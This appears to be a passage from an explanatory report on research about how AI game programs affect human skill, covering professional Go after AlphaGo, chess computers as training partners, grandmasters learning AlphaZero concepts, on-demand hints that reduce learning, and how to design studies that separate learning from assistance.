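More play isn't always good for the player. A company that earns money from play time has a reason to count every extra hour as a success, but a player who meant to stop earlier may disagree.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Neither field study measured lasting skill. Go provides better evidence because professionals play tournament games without computer help, so each game tests their unaided skill.

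*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The study used KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

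Players also became more original. For each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence never seen in earlier records. After 2016 this move came earlier in the game, even though it should come later as records accumulate, because more sequences have already been played.

Before the programs, these original moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and original moves by 1.11, so original moves were only about 0.09 points worse.

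Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the next move. Quality still improved between moves 21 and 50.
- Players also got better at replying when an opponent departed from the program's best line.

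These checks are good evidence that players learned something more general than a list of moves. They don't prove that the programs caused the improvement, because every professional in the data went through the same change, which left no comparison group.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a separate natural experiment involving Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs. Their play did not improve significantly, while that of players with access did. Military service could have held players back in other ways, but the comparison and the timing of the improvement together make it likely that the programs improved professional play.

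Professional go players have learned from programs by studying with them as well as by losing to them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* explains that the programs have become standard tools for teaching and for reviewing games. A program can therefore be very useful for teaching even when players have no hope of beating it.

The best chess players show no comparable jump. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades, with no significant effect so far from the neural-network programs of the late 2010s, possibly because top players had already trained with programs stronger than themselves for more than ten years. The first such program for Go appeared in 2016, so Go players had much more to learn at once.

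### Chess computers as training partners

Early chess computers let researchers study AI opponents that people could beat. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compares how players' ratings changed in Western Europe, where these computers went on sale in 1977, and in the Soviet Union, where they were practically unavailable until 1989. The data cover over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

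Access to chess computers raised ratings by about 11 Elo points on average. Between two previously equal players, that increases the expected score from 50% to about 51.6%. The effect is small, but the data showed only where players lived, not whether they owned a computer. If half of the Western players never used one, the average effect on those who did would be about 22 points.

The two regions differed in many ways besides computers, so the researchers looked for more specific signs:

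- The regions had similar trends before 1977, moved apart while only the West had computers, and came back together after 1989.
- Only players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time benefited.
- Players in countries with few chess events gained more, as one would expect if the machines replaced scarce human opponents.
- Early computers always opened the same way as White, so people mostly took White themselves. Their moves improved more with White than with Black, although this difference wasn't statistically significant.

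The second result shows that an opponent can be too weak for players to learn from. But strong opponents also had a drawback, as players with access to computers were less likely to win after an opponent blundered. This is probably because the computers made fewer careless mistakes than people do, so players who trained with them got less practice at spotting and punishing such mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a program might train people better if it blundered occasionally.

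This is a mixed carry-over effect because the same players had become better overall but worse at one part of the game. Measuring only their ratings would have missed the decline.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to directly teach people what AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, had learned about chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the plans it chose from inferior ones. They kept a pattern only if it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero play better and seemed to be missing from human games.

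Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took a three-phase test. First they tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these ideas. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles. Finally they tried to solve new puzzles based on the same ideas, without help. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
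|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Given those counts, the ordinary standard error across the 13 ideas would be at least 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, but much less clearly.

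The unseen puzzles are the best feature of this test, since the grandmasters couldn't pass by remembering solutions. The test's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a grandmaster may just look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think such experienced players are less prone to it.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" included a good control when it tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the ideas. Another copy was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned less. Giving some grandmasters random positions too would show whether the grandmasters in the study had learned the particular ideas or just a taste for surprising moves. Testing them again some months later would show whether any of it lasted.

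### Help during practice

A chess program can also help its opponent by revealing the best move during a game. Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani tested how this affects learning. According to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, 216 chess club members trained online at home for 12 weeks. They played against a program set to their level, according to the researchers' *Research platform overview*, and everyone received automatic tips at important moments. One group could also ask for the best move at any time.

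That group's performance improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the group that got only the automatic tips (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*). INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that students also knew they relied on the help too much, but their use of it grew over the weeks. Letting people decide when to get help is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

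The harm to these students was that they improved less than they might have, not that they lost skill. The comparison was between two amounts of AI help, so it doesn't show whether either group did better than it would have without any.

Whether people ask for help after a failure or a success seems to matter too. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform. Players who had a program review their failures did better later, while those who had it review their successes did worse. Players were far more likely to ask for a review after a success. They chose which games to review, so differences between players may explain part of the gap in later performance.

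Evidence from outside games is mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several tests that researchers gave after taking AI help away:

- In a school mathematics experiment, unrestricted AI help improved practice results, but students later did worse without it than students who had never had it. A tutor designed to guide them instead of giving answers largely prevented this.
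- Experiments in mathematics and reading found that people gave up sooner, and did worse, immediately after a short period of AI help.
- Another experiment found benefits during use and no later loss of skill.
- In several hospitals, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

The colonoscopy result is the most worrying because these doctors already had the skill. But the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the rate. According to the review, such results don't establish a durable loss. A doctor who has just stopped using AI may need a week to get used to working without it, and a test on the first day would make this temporary difficulty look like lost skill.

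Few experiments run long enough to measure lasting effects. One exception is *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, in which students learned about AI either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods and took a surprise test 45 days later. Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests* that the students who had used ChatGPT remembered less. The test measured memory for facts, and skill at a game may fade differently.

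### Separating learning from help

To find out whether people learned anything, researchers have to test them without help before practice, soon after it and again weeks later. They also need at least one comparison group, preferably with random assignment. Suppose that three groups of chess players take tests of 20 puzzles, with invented results:

| Average puzzles solved | Before, no help | During practice | Next day, no help | Six weeks later, no help |
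|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with hints | 8 | 17 | 10 | 9 |
| Practice without hints | 8 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| No practice | 8 | not measured | 8 | 8 |

During practice, hints increase the number of puzzles solved by 17 − 11 = 6. Six weeks later, their effect compared with ordinary practice is (9 − 8) − (12 − 8) = −3 puzzles. This is again a difference-in-differences estimate, but random assignment makes the parallel-trends assumption much more plausible.

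The players who had hints learned a little, since they solved one more puzzle than before and one more than people who didn't practise. Researchers who studied only the players with hints would report a small success. If those players had solved six puzzles at the end while the group without practice still solved eight, that would be evidence of lost skill. Without a group that didn't practise, researchers couldn't tell slower learning from lost skill unless scores fell below their starting level, and even then people who didn't practise might have declined too.

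Each test needs new puzzles of equal difficulty, or people may remember the answers. If the aim is to get better at playing people, later tests should include games against unfamiliar human opponents. Puzzles taken from games played by computers might have missed the weakness that Gaessler and Piezunka found, because it appeared only when an opponent blundered.

Researchers also have to decide whether to fix the practice time or let people stop when they like. Suppose that people gain three points of skill per hour against a strong program but most give up after four hours, while they gain two points per hour against a weaker program and stay for ten. With equal practice time, they learn more from the strong program. If they can stop when they like, they typically gain 12 points from the strong program and 20 from the weaker one. Fixed practice time is right for a chess school with set lessons,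 and open-ended practice for a game that people play at home. In either case, the final test has to include those who gave up, or the strong program's results will come only from people who were willing to keep losing to it.
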